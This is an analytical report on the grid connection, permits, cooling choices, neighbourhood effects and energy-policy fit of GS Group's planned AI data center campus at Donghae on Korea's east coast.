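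Operators can smooth the load in three main ways. They can limit how quickly the chips change their power use, run pointless calculations during the pauses, or install batteries or capacitors to absorb the difference. Pointless calculations waste electricity. Storage needs little energy capacity, since covering a 360 MW gap for ten seconds takes only 1 MWh, but it must deliver high power and survive millions of cycles. Ordinary backup batteries, which sit idle most of the time, are poorly suited to this.

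A more dangerous change occurs when a whole campus disconnects from the grid at once. A lightning strike can make the voltage dip for a fraction of a second, and backup systems may respond by switching every hall to batteries. In July 2024, a line fault in Northern Virginia caused about 60 data centers to switch this way, and the grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand within moments.

The same event would be harder to manage in Donghae while the transmission lines from the coast are full. If 1.2 GW of local demand suddenly disappeared, those lines would have no room for the surplus electricity. Grid operators would have to guard against this as they do against the failure of a line, which would reduce the benefit of putting a large customer on the coast. GS can lower the risk by setting its equipment to tolerate short voltage dips and to return to the grid gradually.

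### What GS and LS Electric have disclosed

LS Electric, one of Korea's main makers of grid equipment, signed a memorandum on AI data centers with GS Group's builder, GS E&C, on 10 August. LS Electric is to supply very-high-voltage transformers, switchboards and gas-insulated switchgear, which encloses circuit breakers in sealed metal cases to save space. GS E&C is to oversee construction, according to Asia Business Daily's *LS Electric and GS Engineering & Construction Target 'AI Data Centers'*.

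The companies will also work on direct-current distribution. Servers and batteries run on direct current, but a conventional data center receives alternating current and may convert it back and forth several times before it reaches the chips. Each conversion loses a little power as heat. Saving 3 percent of the first block's power would free 3 MW for servers or cooling.

The memorandum covers the two companies' data center business in general. 장 lists LS Electric among GS's partners for Donghae, but neither company has announced a firm equipment order for the campus. GS has not disclosed the capacity of the underground line, the design of its substation or any limit KEPCO has set on load swings.

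### Signs of delay

The first block is due in the second quarter of 2028, so power should reach it early that year to leave time for tests. The dates below allow about a year for cable-laying and for the first transformers, and two years for the 345 kV equipment. These dates are estimates and do not come from GS or KEPCO.

| By | What should have happened |
|---|---|
| End of March 2027 | GS has permits to lay the underground line and has ordered transformers and switchgear for the first block |
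| Mid-2027 | KEPCO has signed a supply agreement with megawatts and dates, named the substation works for the later blocks and ordered the equipment |
| Mid-2027 | GS has identified the land for the other 500 MW and a cable route to it |
| Early 2028 | KEPCO has switched on the first cable and GS is testing the halls |
| End of 2028 | Workers are laying the 345 kV cables and enlarging the substation |

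The line permit deserves the closest attention at first, because 배's list of the main approvals completed before the groundbreaking includes no permit for the line or a substation. The lack of a disclosed equipment order would be weaker evidence. LS Electric, as a listed company, must disclose contracts that are large relative to its sales, but an order for 100 MW may be too small to qualify.

KEPCO also has a public online map, launched in 2022, that shows spare supply capacity at 83 substations of 345 kV across the country, according to Kwon in *Regional Available Power Capacity Can Now Be Checked*. KEPCO designed it for companies planning data centers and other large loads. If the map shows much less than 1.2 GW at Donghae in 2027, and KEPCO has neither reserved capacity for GS nor announced an expansion, the blocks due in 2029 are unlikely to have power on time.

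## The power system impact assessment and other permits

A new user of 10 MW or more must pass a power system impact assessment before KEPCO connects it. The assessment examines, at the planning stage, how the new load would affect the surrounding grid. GS has passed it for at least the first 100 MW at Donghae. The main uncertainty about the campus's permits is how much of the other 2.3 GW the result covers.

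### How the assessment works

The assessment's legal basis is the distributed energy law, which also allows direct electricity sales in special zones. The government began a trial of the assessment in August 2024 because data centers were crowding into areas with too little grid capacity. According to *데이터센터 수도권 진입장벽 더 높인다* (이, 2026), the climate ministry put permanent rules into force on 16 November 2026. The rules apply nationwide, but the ministry can exempt some areas depending on grid conditions.

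After the developer applies, KEPCO checks whether it can supply the requested power at that location. If the project passes, the developer submits a written assessment for a full review. Reviewers score the assessment and notify the developer of the result. The developer then has one year to apply for a grid connection, according to 최 (2026), in *AIDC '알박기' 막아야”…전력계통평가 신청 물량 93%가 데이터센터*.

A project that fails the assessment cannot connect to the grid as planned. In practice, its developer has to request less power, improve the plan or find another site, and then reapply. A project that passes still needs a supply agreement with KEPCO.

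The review has a technical part worth 55 points and a non-technical part worth 45. The normal pass mark is 70.

| Part | Item | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Spare supply capacity | 25 |
| Technical | Difficulty of securing that capacity | 20 |
| Technical | Measures to limit the effect on the power supply | 10 |
| Non-technical | Electricity self-sufficiency | 10 |
| Non-technical | Economic and social benefits | 10 |
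| Non-technical | Fit with electricity policy | 10 |
| Non-technical | Contribution to national policy | 10 |
| Non-technical | Stability of the project | 5 |

Reviewers also make a yes-or-no judgment on whether the grid can keep its voltage within the proper range. They can deduct 15 points if the developer has not applied for the appropriate supply voltage. GS could lose those points at Donghae if it applied for a 154 kV supply for a 700 MW load, because KEPCO's standard for a load of that size is 345 kV.

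Further adjustments depend largely on location. A project gains 5 points if it receives support under a special act and 5 if it provides a site outside the capital region. Reviewers add or subtract up to 15 points for its effect on the geographical spread of demand. A project can also lose 5 points under a new item for the density of power use. The source gives no formula for this item. If it compares power with land area, Donghae is a likely candidate for the deduction, since 700 MW on 264,000 square metres is about 2.7 kilowatts per square metre.

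These adjustments are large enough to decide the result. A provincial project with all the bonuses and no deductions would need only 45 of the 100 basic points to reach 80. It could score nothing for spare capacity or the difficulty of securing it and still pass, unless the rules set a separate minimum for the technical part. A pass outside the capital region is therefore weak evidence that the local grid has spare capacity. GS passed during the trial, when the points may have been different, and its score is not public.

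### What Donghae has passed

Gangwon Province and GS completed the power system impact assessment within three months of their July agreement, and the city granted the building permit for the 100 MW block in October, according to Korean press reports cited by Voltgrid News. These dates fit the September reports by 김 and 함.

No public source settles whether the assessment covers 100 MW, 1.2 GW or an amount in between. 김 links it to phase one, which would mean 1.2 GW. 배 and 장, who relied on the province's and GS's accounts of the groundbreaking, mention the assessment but give no capacity for it. None of the reports connects it with the full 2.4 GW.

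The assessment may have covered less than 1.2 GW, for two reasons. First, the Seoul Economic Daily, as cited by Voltgrid News, reported "building and power permits" only for the 100 MW block. Korean law has no single power permit for a customer, so the newspaper may have meant the assessment. Second, GS has not announced a location for 500 MW of phase one, and reviewers can hardly judge spare capacity at an unknown location. Unless GS gave them an undisclosed location, the result probably covers no more than the 700 MW main site.

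The power shortage that 이 described in early September does not contradict 김's report about a week later. The assessment's scoring takes into account capacity that KEPCO has not yet built, so GS could have passed with a large load because of planned substation work.

KEPCO's website gives the number and capacity of assessed projects by region and by industry. If the total capacity for data centers in Gangwon is below 1.2 GW, the assessment cannot cover all of phase one. A higher total would not confirm that it does, because other projects might account for it.

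The permits known or likely for each part of the campus are as follows.

| Part of the campus | Impact assessment | Industrial complex plan | Building permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First block, 100 MW | Passed | Changed | Granted in October 2026 |
| Rest of the main site, 600 MW | Possibly passed | Probably covered by the same change | None reported |
| Additional land, 500 MW | Doubtful without a known location | Depends on the location | None reported |
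| Phase two, 1.2 GW | None reported | Depends on the location | None reported |

Passing the impact assessment for all of phase one would also give GS a deadline of about September 2027 to apply to connect the whole 1.2 GW. It could hardly do that for the last 500 MW without a site.

The November rules forbid developers from transferring a result notice to a third party. Lenders in project finance usually want a separate company to own the asset and owe the debt. If GS set up such a company for the later blocks, the ministry would have to decide whether that company counted as a third party. It is not public which GS company holds the current notice, or whether the ban applies to notices issued during the trial.

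### The higher pass mark near Seoul

Since 16 November, a data center in the capital region has needed 75 points instead of 70 to pass the power system impact assessment. The change also applies to developers who had already submitted their assessments but were still waiting for a result. Donghae is outside the region, so the pass mark there is still 70. GS may benefit from the change, because tenants that cannot find space near Seoul have more reason to consider the east coast.

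The five extra points come on top of the adjustment for the spread of demand. A project near Seoul that loses the full 15 points in that adjustment and gets no bonus now needs 90 of the 100 basic points. Since the region has little spare capacity, a large data center would struggle to get that many.

Data center companies object that the government has singled out their industry. The ministry says it did so because data centers constantly draw large amounts of power. Chip factories do too, yet they still need only 70 points, so the companies have a fair complaint about consistency. But data centers account for 93 percent of the capacity in the assessment system, and the ministry has to deal with that demand.

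It is less clear how much the higher mark will achieve. During the trial, the ministry counted 28 data center projects in the capital region, totaling 1.9 GW, and 64 elsewhere, totaling 7 GW, so almost four fifths of the capacity was already going to other regions under the old mark.

### What the AI Data Center Special Act could do for the later blocks

The National Assembly passed the AI Data Center Special Act in May 2026 with support from both main parties. The government promulgated it on 9 June, and it takes effect on 10 March 2027. Much of its practical content is in a draft decree that the science ministry published on 20 November. According to *비수도권 50MW 이하 AIDC 전력평가 면제...지원 기준 구체화* (박, 2026), a public hearing is due on 9 December and comments close on 30 December, so the terms could still change.

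The Act comes too late to help the first block get its permits, but it could help the blocks due in 2029. GS is allowing about a year and a half to build the first 100 MW, and at that pace it could start building the last blocks of phase one as late as mid-2028.

To benefit, a site must first qualify as an AI data center. Under the draft, its AI racks must have a designed power of at least 5 MW, or at least 250 kW if they account for half the power of all computing equipment. The campus would easily pass, and the draft expressly includes landlords that provide powered and cooled space for other companies' racks.

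The margin on the efficiency test is narrower. The facility's total design power may be at most 1.5 times that of its computing equipment. The Hanam data center that served as a comparison for Donghae has a ratio of 1.57 and would narrowly fail if its published figures are design values. If GS's 1.2 GW is the IT load, phase one could have a total design power of up to 1.8 GW and still qualify.

#### The exemption for small sites

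Outside the capital region, AI data centers with a contract power of up to 50 MW would no longer need the impact assessment. The science ministry had wanted to exempt sites of up to 100 MW, while the climate ministry feared overloading the grid and wanted to stay below 50 MW, according to 최 (2026), in *AIDC 가르는 '기술기준' 나왔다*. 강 (2026), in *비수도권 AIDC 50㎿ 이하 전평 면제…인정 기준도 구체화*, reports that the effect of large data centers on local grids was an argument against the higher limit.

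The exemption is of little use to GS. An outline of the decree in September counted the total contract power when an existing site expands. If the final text keeps that method, GS cannot avoid the assessment by splitting the remaining 1,100 MW of phase one into 22 blocks of 50 MW. Separate contracts for each tenant might avoid it, but the ministries would have an obvious reason to refuse.

#### The fast track

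The ministries also plan a fast track to assess some large projects ahead of others. It would be open to the government's megaprojects, which include Donghae, and to any AI data center whose developer applies for bundled permits. According to 강, the fast track changes the order of assessment but not the scoring.

The fast track's value to GS depends on how much of the campus the existing assessment covers. If it covers all of phase one, GS needs the fast track only for phase two. If it covers only 100 MW, GS still has to get another 1.1 GW through the assessment before it can finish phase one.

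Moving to the front of the queue could save a project a lot of time. By June 2026, projects totaling about 33 GW had passed the first screening but not the full review, while only 7 GW had completed both in nearly two years. At that rate, reviewing the rest would take about nine years. However, many of those projects will never finish the review, and GS's own assessment took three months at most without a formal fast track. GS probably already had something like priority because the president and the province backed the project.

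#### Special zones

The Act allows the government to designate special zones for AI data centers. The ministries intend to drop the non-technical part of the assessment for sites of any size in these zones, because developers complained that it takes a long time to prepare. The climate ministry still has to amend its rules to allow this.

This could save GS paperwork but make the assessment harder to pass, because the bonuses for a provincial site might disappear along with the non-technical items. The ministries have not announced a pass mark for the technical part alone. If they kept the same proportion, a project would need 38.5 of the 55 points, and one with no spare supply capacity could get at most 30. GS would then need KEPCO to have enlarged the Donghae substation, or at least to have firm plans to do so.

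Public funding is the more promising benefit. The Act allows national and local governments to build or subsidise power and water facilities in a zone, and the draft decree adds roads, energy storage, heat supply and high-speed telecoms. A subsidy for GS's share of the 345-kilovolt connection could be worth more than any saving on permits.

Donghae is not yet in such a zone. 배 reports that Gangwon's governor, Woo Sang-ho, wants one in the province, but local governments can apply only after the Act takes effect and the science ministry invites applications. They must show, among other things, how much load the grid in the proposed zone can take. The ministry then has 90 days to review an application before a national AI committee votes on it, so a designation before June 2027 is practically impossible.

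#### Bundled permits

A developer will be able to ask the science ministry to coordinate its permits. The ministry gets 7 days to send the documents to the other authorities, which have 10 days to check them and reply. If an authority misses its deadline, the ministry can proceed with the documents it has. It then has up to 30 days to review the case and submit it to the national AI committee.

These steps could take 47 days before the committee decides, and the authorities start their own permit procedures only after that. The province and the city moved quickly on the first block, so bundling would help GS more if the additional land were in another city or needed approval from national bodies with less interest in the project.

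Some smaller concessions would lower construction costs. The draft cuts the required number of parking spaces by 20 percent and lets provinces and cities reduce it further. Outside the capital region, it also leaves server and cooling rooms out of the floor area that determines how much a developer must spend on public art.

### Capacity held without building

Between August 2024 and June 2026, developers applied for assessments covering 67.4 GW, of which 62.8 GW was for data centers. That is about as much as the whole country uses on average, and more than three times the data center capacity the government plans for 2035. Some developers must be applying for more sites than they intend to build on.

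A developer who holds grid capacity without using it can keep out a competitor that is ready to build. Koreans call this *albakgi*, a term from property speculation for occupying a plot that someone else will need. In September 최 warned that the planned exemption would make this easier. A developer who skips the assessment also escapes its one-year deadline for requesting a connection, and the decree's outline at the time set no replacement. A person involved in drafting the decree replied that the Act did not authorize it to address this.

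The science ministry has since changed its position. Under the November draft, developers must notify the ministry before they start construction and name a starting date within a year of the notification. The ministry is also considering legislation. The new rule should deter developers who have neither land nor money, but 박 mentions no deadline for finishing construction, so a developer could dig foundations, stop, and still keep the capacity.

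GS has started construction and has a power station next door, so it is a more serious developer than the ones the critics have in mind. But if its assessment covers 1.2 GW, it has a claim on 1.1 GW of capacity without building permits or a signed tenant for it. Other companies that want to build on the Gangwon coast may have to wait for that capacity or hope that GS gives some of it up. A firm schedule for each block, under which GS returns unused capacity to KEPCO if it falls behind, would be fair to those companies but would make lenders more nervous about the later blocks.

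### A bill for another local permit

The ministries are trying to speed up permits, but some lawmakers want to add a new one. According to 최 (2026), in *AIDC 특별법 시행 넉 달 전인데 '지자체장 허가' 개정안 추진?*, Chae Hyun-il and nine colleagues have introduced an amendment that would require large new AI data centers and major expansions of existing ones to get approval from a governor, mayor or district head, separate from the building permit. The official would have to consult the science minister, publish the plans and hear from neighbours, and then consider emergency arrangements and the effect on homes and schools.

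The bill originated in Yeongdeungpo, a district of Seoul with four data centers in operation and nine more on the way, some of them next to schools. Chae's office says it does not oppose building quickly, but the Act lets the government decide whether to set standards for consulting residents. Companies answer that another procedure without clear criteria and deadlines would make their schedules less certain. A science ministry official expects the National Assembly to examine the bill carefully because it creates a new regulatory power.

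Both sides have a point. The bill's effect would depend largely on the size at which the permit applies, which the bill leaves to a decree. A low threshold would cover the crowded sites in Yeongdeungpo, while a high one might miss them and apply mainly to giant campuses such as Donghae, where the problem that prompted the bill hardly exists.

If the bill passed, GS would probably need the new approval for phase two and perhaps for the later blocks of phase one. The current governor would be unlikely to refuse it, and the city also supports the project. The risk would grow if phase two were delayed, because the next local elections are in June 2030 and a new governor or mayor might attach conditions or refuse approval.

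## Cooling, water and effects on neighbours

GS has not published a cooling design for the campus. Voltgrid News found none in the reports on the groundbreaking, only a remark by GS in Digital Today that seawater could be an option in the future. Judging by that wording, the first block, due in 2028, is unlikely to use seawater.

### What GS and its partners have agreed

GS companies signed several agreements related to cooling in October and November. On 13 October, the builder GS E&C agreed with LG Electronics and GRC, an American specialist, to develop immersion cooling, in which servers sit in non-conductive oil. GS E&C is to draw up a standard building design and run a test bed, according to *LG전자, GS건설·美 GRC와 AIDC 액침냉각 기술 공동개발* (황, 2026). Immersion cooling is a risky choice for halls due in 18 months because GS E&C still has to test it, but it could suit later blocks.

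GS Caltex, GS Group's oil refiner, is to handle liquid cooling under the group's November memorandum with the steelmaker POSCO, according to EconoTimes' *Posco and GS Group Plan Joint Work on AI Data Center Construction* (2026). GS Caltex already sells immersion fluid, so it will probably supply the coolant. Under a separate agreement, Honeywell, GS E&C, LS Electric and LG Uplus aim to shorten construction by removing duplicated work between design and commissioning, according to Edaily's *GS건설, LS일렉·LGU+·하니웰과 'AI 데이터센터 원팀' 결성* (2026).

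The newest agreement dates from 30 November, two days after the groundbreaking. LG Electronics is to supply liquid-cooling equipment, and GS Neotek, a GS-affiliated contractor, is to install it. Voltgrid News' *LG Electronics, GS Neotek Sign MOU on AI Data Center Liquid Cooling* (2026) notes that the memorandum names no customer. LG's current pumping unit can handle 2.6 MW of heat, so the first block would need about 40 units and phase one about 460.

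These agreements make liquid cooling at the chips very likely, but they cover only cooling inside the building. How the campus releases the heat outdoors will determine how much water it needs and what its neighbours notice.

### From the chips to the outdoors

A conventional data center blows cold air through its servers. Air cooling typically stops working at 20 to 30 kW per rack, while racks full of GPUs can draw more than 200 kW, according to The Investor. Direct-to-chip cooling instead pumps liquid through metal plates attached to the GPUs. Korean companies have little experience with it at scale. LG CNS, a large data center builder and operator, is only now installing its first such system.

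The liquid that cools the chips circulates in a closed loop. A heat exchanger, in which two liquids flow on opposite sides of thin metal plates, passes the heat to a second loop that leads out of the hall. Outside, dry coolers (large radiators with fans) can release the heat into the air, a cooling tower can remove it by evaporating water, or another heat exchanger can transfer it to the sea. If the outside air or water is too warm, the operator adds chillers, which work like refrigerators and use far more electricity than fans or pumps.

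At full draw, phase one would have to get rid of about 1.2 GW of heat. Warming a cubic metre of seawater by 1°C takes about 4.09 megajoules (MJ), and evaporating a cubic metre of fresh water takes about 2,450 MJ:

1,200 MW ÷ (4.09 MJ × 7°C) = about 42 cubic metres of seawater a second

1,200 MW ÷ 2,450 MJ = 0.49 cubic metres of fresh water a second, or about 42,000 a day

The table gives the quantities for each stage if a single method removed all the heat.

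| Stage | Air warmed by 10°C | Fresh water evaporated | Seawater warmed by 7°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First block, 100 MW | 8,300 m³ a second | 3,500 m³ a day | 3.5 m³ a second |
| Main site, 700 MW | 58,000 m³ a second | 25,000 m³ a day | 24 m³ a second |
| Phase one, 1.2 GW | 100,000 m³ a second | 42,000 m³ a day | 42 m³ a second |
| Full campus, 2.4 GW | 200,000 m³ a second | 85,000 m³ a day | 84 m³ a second |

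If GS's 1.2 GW refers to IT load and the site draws 1.44 GW, all the figures for phase one rise by a fifth.

### Outside air

Air cooling needs almost no water, no pipes to the coast and no permission to use the sea. It is also available at the scale GS needs. *LG Electronics secures North American AI data center cooling deal* (Ko, 2026) reports that LG has agreed to supply air-cooled chillers for North American AI data centers with a combined capacity of more than 5 GW. LG also describes air-cooled chillers as a way to remove heat from immersed servers, so GS could use them with either kind of liquid cooling.

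The main drawback is that chillers use a lot of electricity. On a hot day they need roughly one unit of electricity for every four units of heat they remove. If they handled all of phase one's heat, they would draw about 300 MW, three times the power of the first block. Dry coolers would need perhaps 20 to 40 MW for their fans.

Newer chips reduce the need for chillers. Nvidia, the largest maker of GPUs, says its Vera Rubin systems can run on cooling water as warm as 45°C. A dry cooler usually brings water to within 5 to 10°C of the outside air, so it could serve such chips even on a 35°C day. Memory, network equipment and power supplies still release perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the heat into the air of the hall, and removing that takes colder water. GS would therefore need some chillers, but far fewer.

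Dry coolers and chillers also take up a lot of space, which is scarce on the main site. Salt in the sea air corrodes their thin metal fins unless the manufacturer coats them.

### Fresh water

Cooling towers outperform dry coolers on hot days because evaporation can cool water below the air temperature, but the local water supply would limit their use at Donghae. Koreans use about 300 litres of tap water per person a day, or about 27,000 cubic metres a day for a city of just under 90,000. Removing all of phase one's heat by evaporation would take more than one and a half times that amount. Towers also have to flush out some water regularly to limit mineral build-up, and replacing it could add another quarter.

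The first block alone would need 3,500 cubic metres of water a day, an eighth of the city's estimated use. The city might be able to supply that in a normal year, but the Gangwon coast is prone to drought. In August 2025 the government declared a disaster in Gangneung, about 35 km up the coast, after Gangneung's main reservoir fell to about 15 percent of capacity.

GS could use evaporative cooling only in the hottest weeks. That would cut yearly water use but not peak daily demand, which would probably come in the driest part of the summer. Treated sewage is another possible source, but a city of Donghae's size produces perhaps 20,000 cubic metres a day, less than half of what phase one would need.

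w.media's account of Gangwon Province's promise to supply the site gives no volume of water. A figure of a few hundred cubic metres a day would mean that GS plans to use air or the sea, while thousands would point to cooling towers.

### The sea

Cooling with seawater would save the fresh water and most of the electricity for chillers. Pumping phase one's 42 cubic metres a second would take about 5 MW for every 10 metres of lift, including friction in the pipes. But the works would be large. At a typical speed of 2.5 metres a second, that flow would fill three pipes with an inside diameter of 2.7 metres, and GS would need three more to return the water.

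Coastal coal stations in Korea normally use seawater to cool their condensers, which turn used steam back into water. A station the size of the Bukpyeong coal plant sheds about 1.4 GW of heat this way at full output. Carrying that heat away takes roughly 49 cubic metres of seawater a second, if the water again warms by 7°C. Phase one would need nearly as much seawater as a station of that size.

The plant reportedly runs at 30 percent of capacity, so it has spare pumping capacity that the campus could use by sharing its intake. But the plant would need that capacity back if it generated more electricity for the campus. If the plant ran at full output and phase one of the campus drew its full power, together they would release about 2.6 GW of heat into the sea, around six times the plant's current average.

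#### Keeping the system working

Salt water corrodes ordinary steel and copper, so operators run it through titanium heat exchangers, which keep it apart from the fresh water that circulates through the buildings. Mussels and barnacles settle in the pipes unless the operator doses the water, usually with chlorine made from seawater. Screens keep out fish and debris but can clog. In March and April 2021, swarms of salps, small jelly-like animals, blocked the intakes at the Hanul nuclear station in Uljin and forced two reactors to shut down twice within about two weeks. A campus on the same coast would need separate intakes or enough air cooling to keep running through such a blockage.

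The surface water off Donghae ranges from about 10°C in late winter to about 25°C in August. Even the August water is cold enough for liquid-cooled chips, but it would return to the sea at about 32°C. A deeper intake would supply colder water, because the East Sea stays under 2°C all year below about 300 metres. Several companies on the Gangwon coast already pump deep water for bottling. GS would need less of this water because it can absorb more heat before it becomes too warm to discharge, but the pipe would have to run several kilometres out to sea.

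#### Permits and fishing

GS would need a permit to occupy public waters with its intake and outfall, and the fisheries ministry would review their effects under a marine assessment law that took effect in January 2025. Surveys for such reviews usually cover all four seasons. If GS started in early 2027, it might finish the studies in 2028 and the pipes a year or two later. Seawater cooling could be ready for the last blocks of phase one at best, and more likely for phase two.

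Warm discharge can drive away cold-water species and weaken seaweed beds, and the intake kills many of the eggs and larvae it draws in. Korean power companies have long paid compensation to fishing communities near their outfalls. At Donghae, fishers could struggle to distinguish the campus's effect from that of the coal plant or the warming of the East Sea. GS should measure water temperatures and catches before discharge begins, because otherwise neither side could prove whether the campus had changed them.

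### Sea and lake cooling elsewhere

Google has cooled its data center in Hamina, Finland, with seawater since 2011. It bought an old paper mill and reused the mill's tunnel, which brings in water from the Gulf of Finland. Google mixes the warm water with fresh seawater before returning it, to limit the rise in temperature. Hamina shows that seawater cooling can run reliably for well over a decade, but the site still uses roughly 10 percent more electricity than its servers alone, about the same as Google's average across all its data centers. The Gulf of Finland is also colder and much less salty than the sea off Donghae.

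At Sines, in Portugal, the developer Start Campus plans 1.2 GW of data centers, the same size as phase one at Donghae. It plans to cool them with seawater and wants to reuse the intake of a neighbouring coal station. That station closed in 2021 and no longer needs its intake, whereas Bukpyeong is supposed to run until 2047.

Korea's own work on seawater cooling is at an early stage. A public research institute has been developing an underwater data center off Ulsan since 2022 with partners including SK Telecom. Asia Business Daily reported a projected cut in cooling power of up to 70 percent. TechRadar's *South Korea just sank $37 million into an underwater data center* puts the project's budget at 51.1 billion won through 2030. An underwater capsule avoids the long pipes that a campus on land would need, so its results will be of little use for judging seawater cooling at Donghae.

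#### The Chuncheon scheme

The province has a more developed plan inland at Chuncheon, where Korea Water Resources Corporation is preparing a site for data centers cooled with deep water from Soyang Dam. The water leaves the dam at 6.7 to 13.4°C depending on the season and averages 9.5°C over the year, according to The Asia Business Daily. The scheme would use 241,000 tonnes a day and warm it to about 14.5°C. The city's water treatment plant would then receive 161,000 tonnes, and 80,000 tonnes would return to the river. Some of the heat would go to greenhouses.

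The project team expects to save about 64 percent of the energy that cooling with outside air would use. That presumably refers to cooling energy alone, since cooling rarely accounts for that much of a data center's consumption. The figure is a forecast, as the site was 25 percent complete and had no data center when the newspaper visited in June.

The published figures are not quite consistent. Warming 241,000 tonnes of water a day by 5°C removes about 58 MW of heat, but the site is supposed to hold about 240 MW of data centers. At full load, either the water will get much warmer than 14.5°C, or other equipment will have to remove three quarters of the heat.

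Donghae could not copy Chuncheon's scheme with fresh water. Phase one would need about 3.6 million cubic metres of seawater a day, more than the average of 3.4 million tonnes a day that the dam releases when it generates power. Chuncheon's water stays cold in August, and the city can use it afterwards. Seawater at Donghae is practically unlimited, but it is warmer in summer and too salty to reuse.

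### What neighbours would notice

이 reports that residents at GS's briefing on 20 November wanted environmental checks to reflect the project's full size. The published accounts of GS's measures against noise and electromagnetic fields give no decibel limits, distances or monitoring points, so it is hard to judge whether the measures are adequate.

Some effects that are minor at 100 MW may not be minor at 1.2 GW. Fans and air-conditioning equipment are the main sources of noise at a data center, according to 田中 (2025), chair of the Japan Data Center Association, who argues that data centers are still quieter than factories. Twelve times as many identical fans at the same distance would raise the sound level by about 11 decibels, which most people hear as roughly twice as loud. Low-frequency noise carries furthest and passes through walls most easily. The environment ministry has had a non-binding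 guideline for it since 2018.

Backup generators are louder but run rarely. 田中 says they are tested about once a month or once a year, inside soundproof casings. With about 400 generators for phase one, monthly testing would mean about 20 tests every working day, or fewer sessions if GS tested several at once.

Local warming, a topic of the November expert lecture that 이 reported on, also depends on the campus's scale. At full draw, the main site would give off 2.7 kW of heat per square metre, more than two and a half times what the midday summer sun delivers. A breeze of 3 metres a second crossing the site, which is about 500 metres wide, would warm by almost 4°C if all the heat mixed into the lowest 100 metres of air. With only the first block running, it would warm by about half a degree. Warm air rises, so people at street level would feel less warming, and the effect would fade with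 distance. On a still summer night, it could still be noticeable in the nearest streets. Seawater cooling would remove most of this heat and much of the fan noise.

Electromagnetic fields are the least serious of these concerns. The field from an underground cable falls off within a few metres, and people above one are normally exposed to far less than Korea's limit of 83.3 microtesla. Besides rerouting the cable, GS could easily reassure people by publishing field measurements taken before and after it is switched on.

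About 20 people protest every morning outside the Geumcheon District office in Seoul against a data center near their apartments, according to The Korea Times' *'Why not Gangnam?'* (2026). Their worries overlap with those in Donghae. In August, Gangwon's governor, Woo Sang-ho, dismissed doubts about the campus's benefits and side effects, arguing that filling empty land was already a gain, Herald Business reported. That argument does not address noise or heat. GS has since promised to keep checking how construction and operation affect the environment and residents' lives, according to 장, but has not said who will measure the effects or what happens if the results are bad.

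### Whether the law requires an environmental impact assessment

Korea's Environmental Impact Assessment Act applies to listed types of project, such as power stations, ports and industrial complexes. Data centers have no category of their own, so the law probably does not require an assessment for the buildings at Donghae. 장 lists the grid assessment, the building permit and the residents' briefing as procedures before the groundbreaking, but no environmental assessment.

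Parts of the project could still fall under the act. Developers of industrial complexes of 150,000 square metres or more need an assessment, so the Bukpyeong No. 2 complex probably had one before anyone planned a data center there. The authorities may have had to do another review when the complex's plan changed. GS would need a new assessment if it developed another complex of that size for the additional 500 MW or for phase two. An overhead 345-kilovolt line of 10 km or more would also need one, but an underground line would not.

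Since June 2024, a special law for Gangwon has let the governor review many of these assessments in place of the environment ministry. The governor, who has promoted the campus more than any other official, could therefore also be the one who judges its effects. An independent review of the whole 1.2 GW, with published noise and temperature forecasts for each stage, would be a reasonable response to what residents asked for on 20 November. GS could commission one without waiting for a legal order.

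The choice of cooling also affects how much scrutiny the campus gets. Seawater cooling would lead to a marine review and talks with fishing communities. Air cooling could go ahead with little more than a building permit, even though nearby residents would notice it more.

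## How the project fits regional, energy and climate policy

Four national policies are relevant to the choice of Donghae: the target for data center capacity, balanced regional development, the use of electricity close to where it is generated, and the end of coal power by 2040. The campus fits the first three reasonably well, but it conflicts with the coal phase-out as long as it makes the Bukpyeong coal plant run more.

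### The megaprojects and the national target

The megaprojects that President Lee Jae Myung presented on 29 June include chip factories and AI data centers. According to *수요 불분명 '3대 메가' 데이터센터, 35년까지 9배 확장?* (손, 2026), companies are to build 8.4 GW of data centers for operation from 2029 and add another 10 GW by 2035, for a total of 18.4 GW. In 2024 South Korea had at least 325 data centers with a combined capacity of just over 2 GW, which is less than the Donghae campus alone would have.

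The first goal probably included the whole campus, because in June GS still expected to finish all 2.4 GW by 2029. With phase two now due in 2030, the government would fall 1.2 GW short of that goal unless another company builds more.

Together the megaprojects would need about 38 GW and 260 TWh a year, over 40 percent of what the country generated in 2025, according to 이 (2026), in *메가프로젝트 전력수요 38GW 더 는다…김성환 “전력은 국가 안보자산*. The government has to fit this demand into the Basic Plan for Electricity Supply and Demand, a 15-year plan that it rewrites every two years. The current 11th plan, adopted in February 2025, forecasts that all Korean data centers will use 30 TWh in 2038. At full draw, phase one of the Donghae campus would use 35 percent of that and the full campus 70 percent.

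The 12th plan, for 2026 to 2040, will replace these figures, but the government has not adopted it. In April the committee drafting it expected AI data centers to need 4.0 GW at peak in 2040, and in August, after the megaprojects, it raised that forecast to 11.9 GW, according to 송 (2026), in *기후장관, AIDC 전력전망치 축소 시사…'12차 전기본 연말∼내년초 보고'*. The Chinese financial site 东方财富网, in *韩国将2040年最大电力需求预测上调至165G吉瓦* (2026), gives 14.2 GW for all data centers. The August revision also raised the forecast for the country's total peak demand in 2040 by as much as 26.8 GW, to 165 GW, according to 이 (2026), in *메가프로젝트發 전력수요 급증…2040년 최대전력 165GW까지 높인다*.

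| Forecast or target | Amount | Full campus as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 11th plan, all data centers in 2038 | 30 TWh | 70 percent |
| April 2026 draft, AI data centers in 2040 | 4.0 GW | 60 percent |
| August 2026 draft, AI data centers in 2040 | 11.9 GW | 20 percent |
| National target for 2035 | 18.4 GW | 13 percent |

The August forecast is well below the target, even though it looks five years further ahead. Part of the gap may exist because data centers rarely draw their full capacity. But the committee also left out projects it considered too vague, and the climate minister, Kim Sung-whan, may cut the forecast again. Kim told the National Assembly on 26 October that companies had been very hopeful in June and that fewer projects were firm than expected. 이데일리's *김성환 “AIDC 전력수요 확정된 사업 많지 않아…12차 전기본에 현실적 반영* (2026) reports that the ministry will weigh how likely each project is to go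 ahead. Kim expects to send the plan to the Assembly in late December or early January, after a citizens' panel on nuclear power meets from 11 to 13 December.

The decision matters to GS because KEPCO bases its long-term grid plans on this forecast. The first block should be easy to include, since GS is already building it. Phase two has no announced site or grid assessment. If the planners leave phase two out, KEPCO will have little reason to build the lines and substations it needs in time for 2030.

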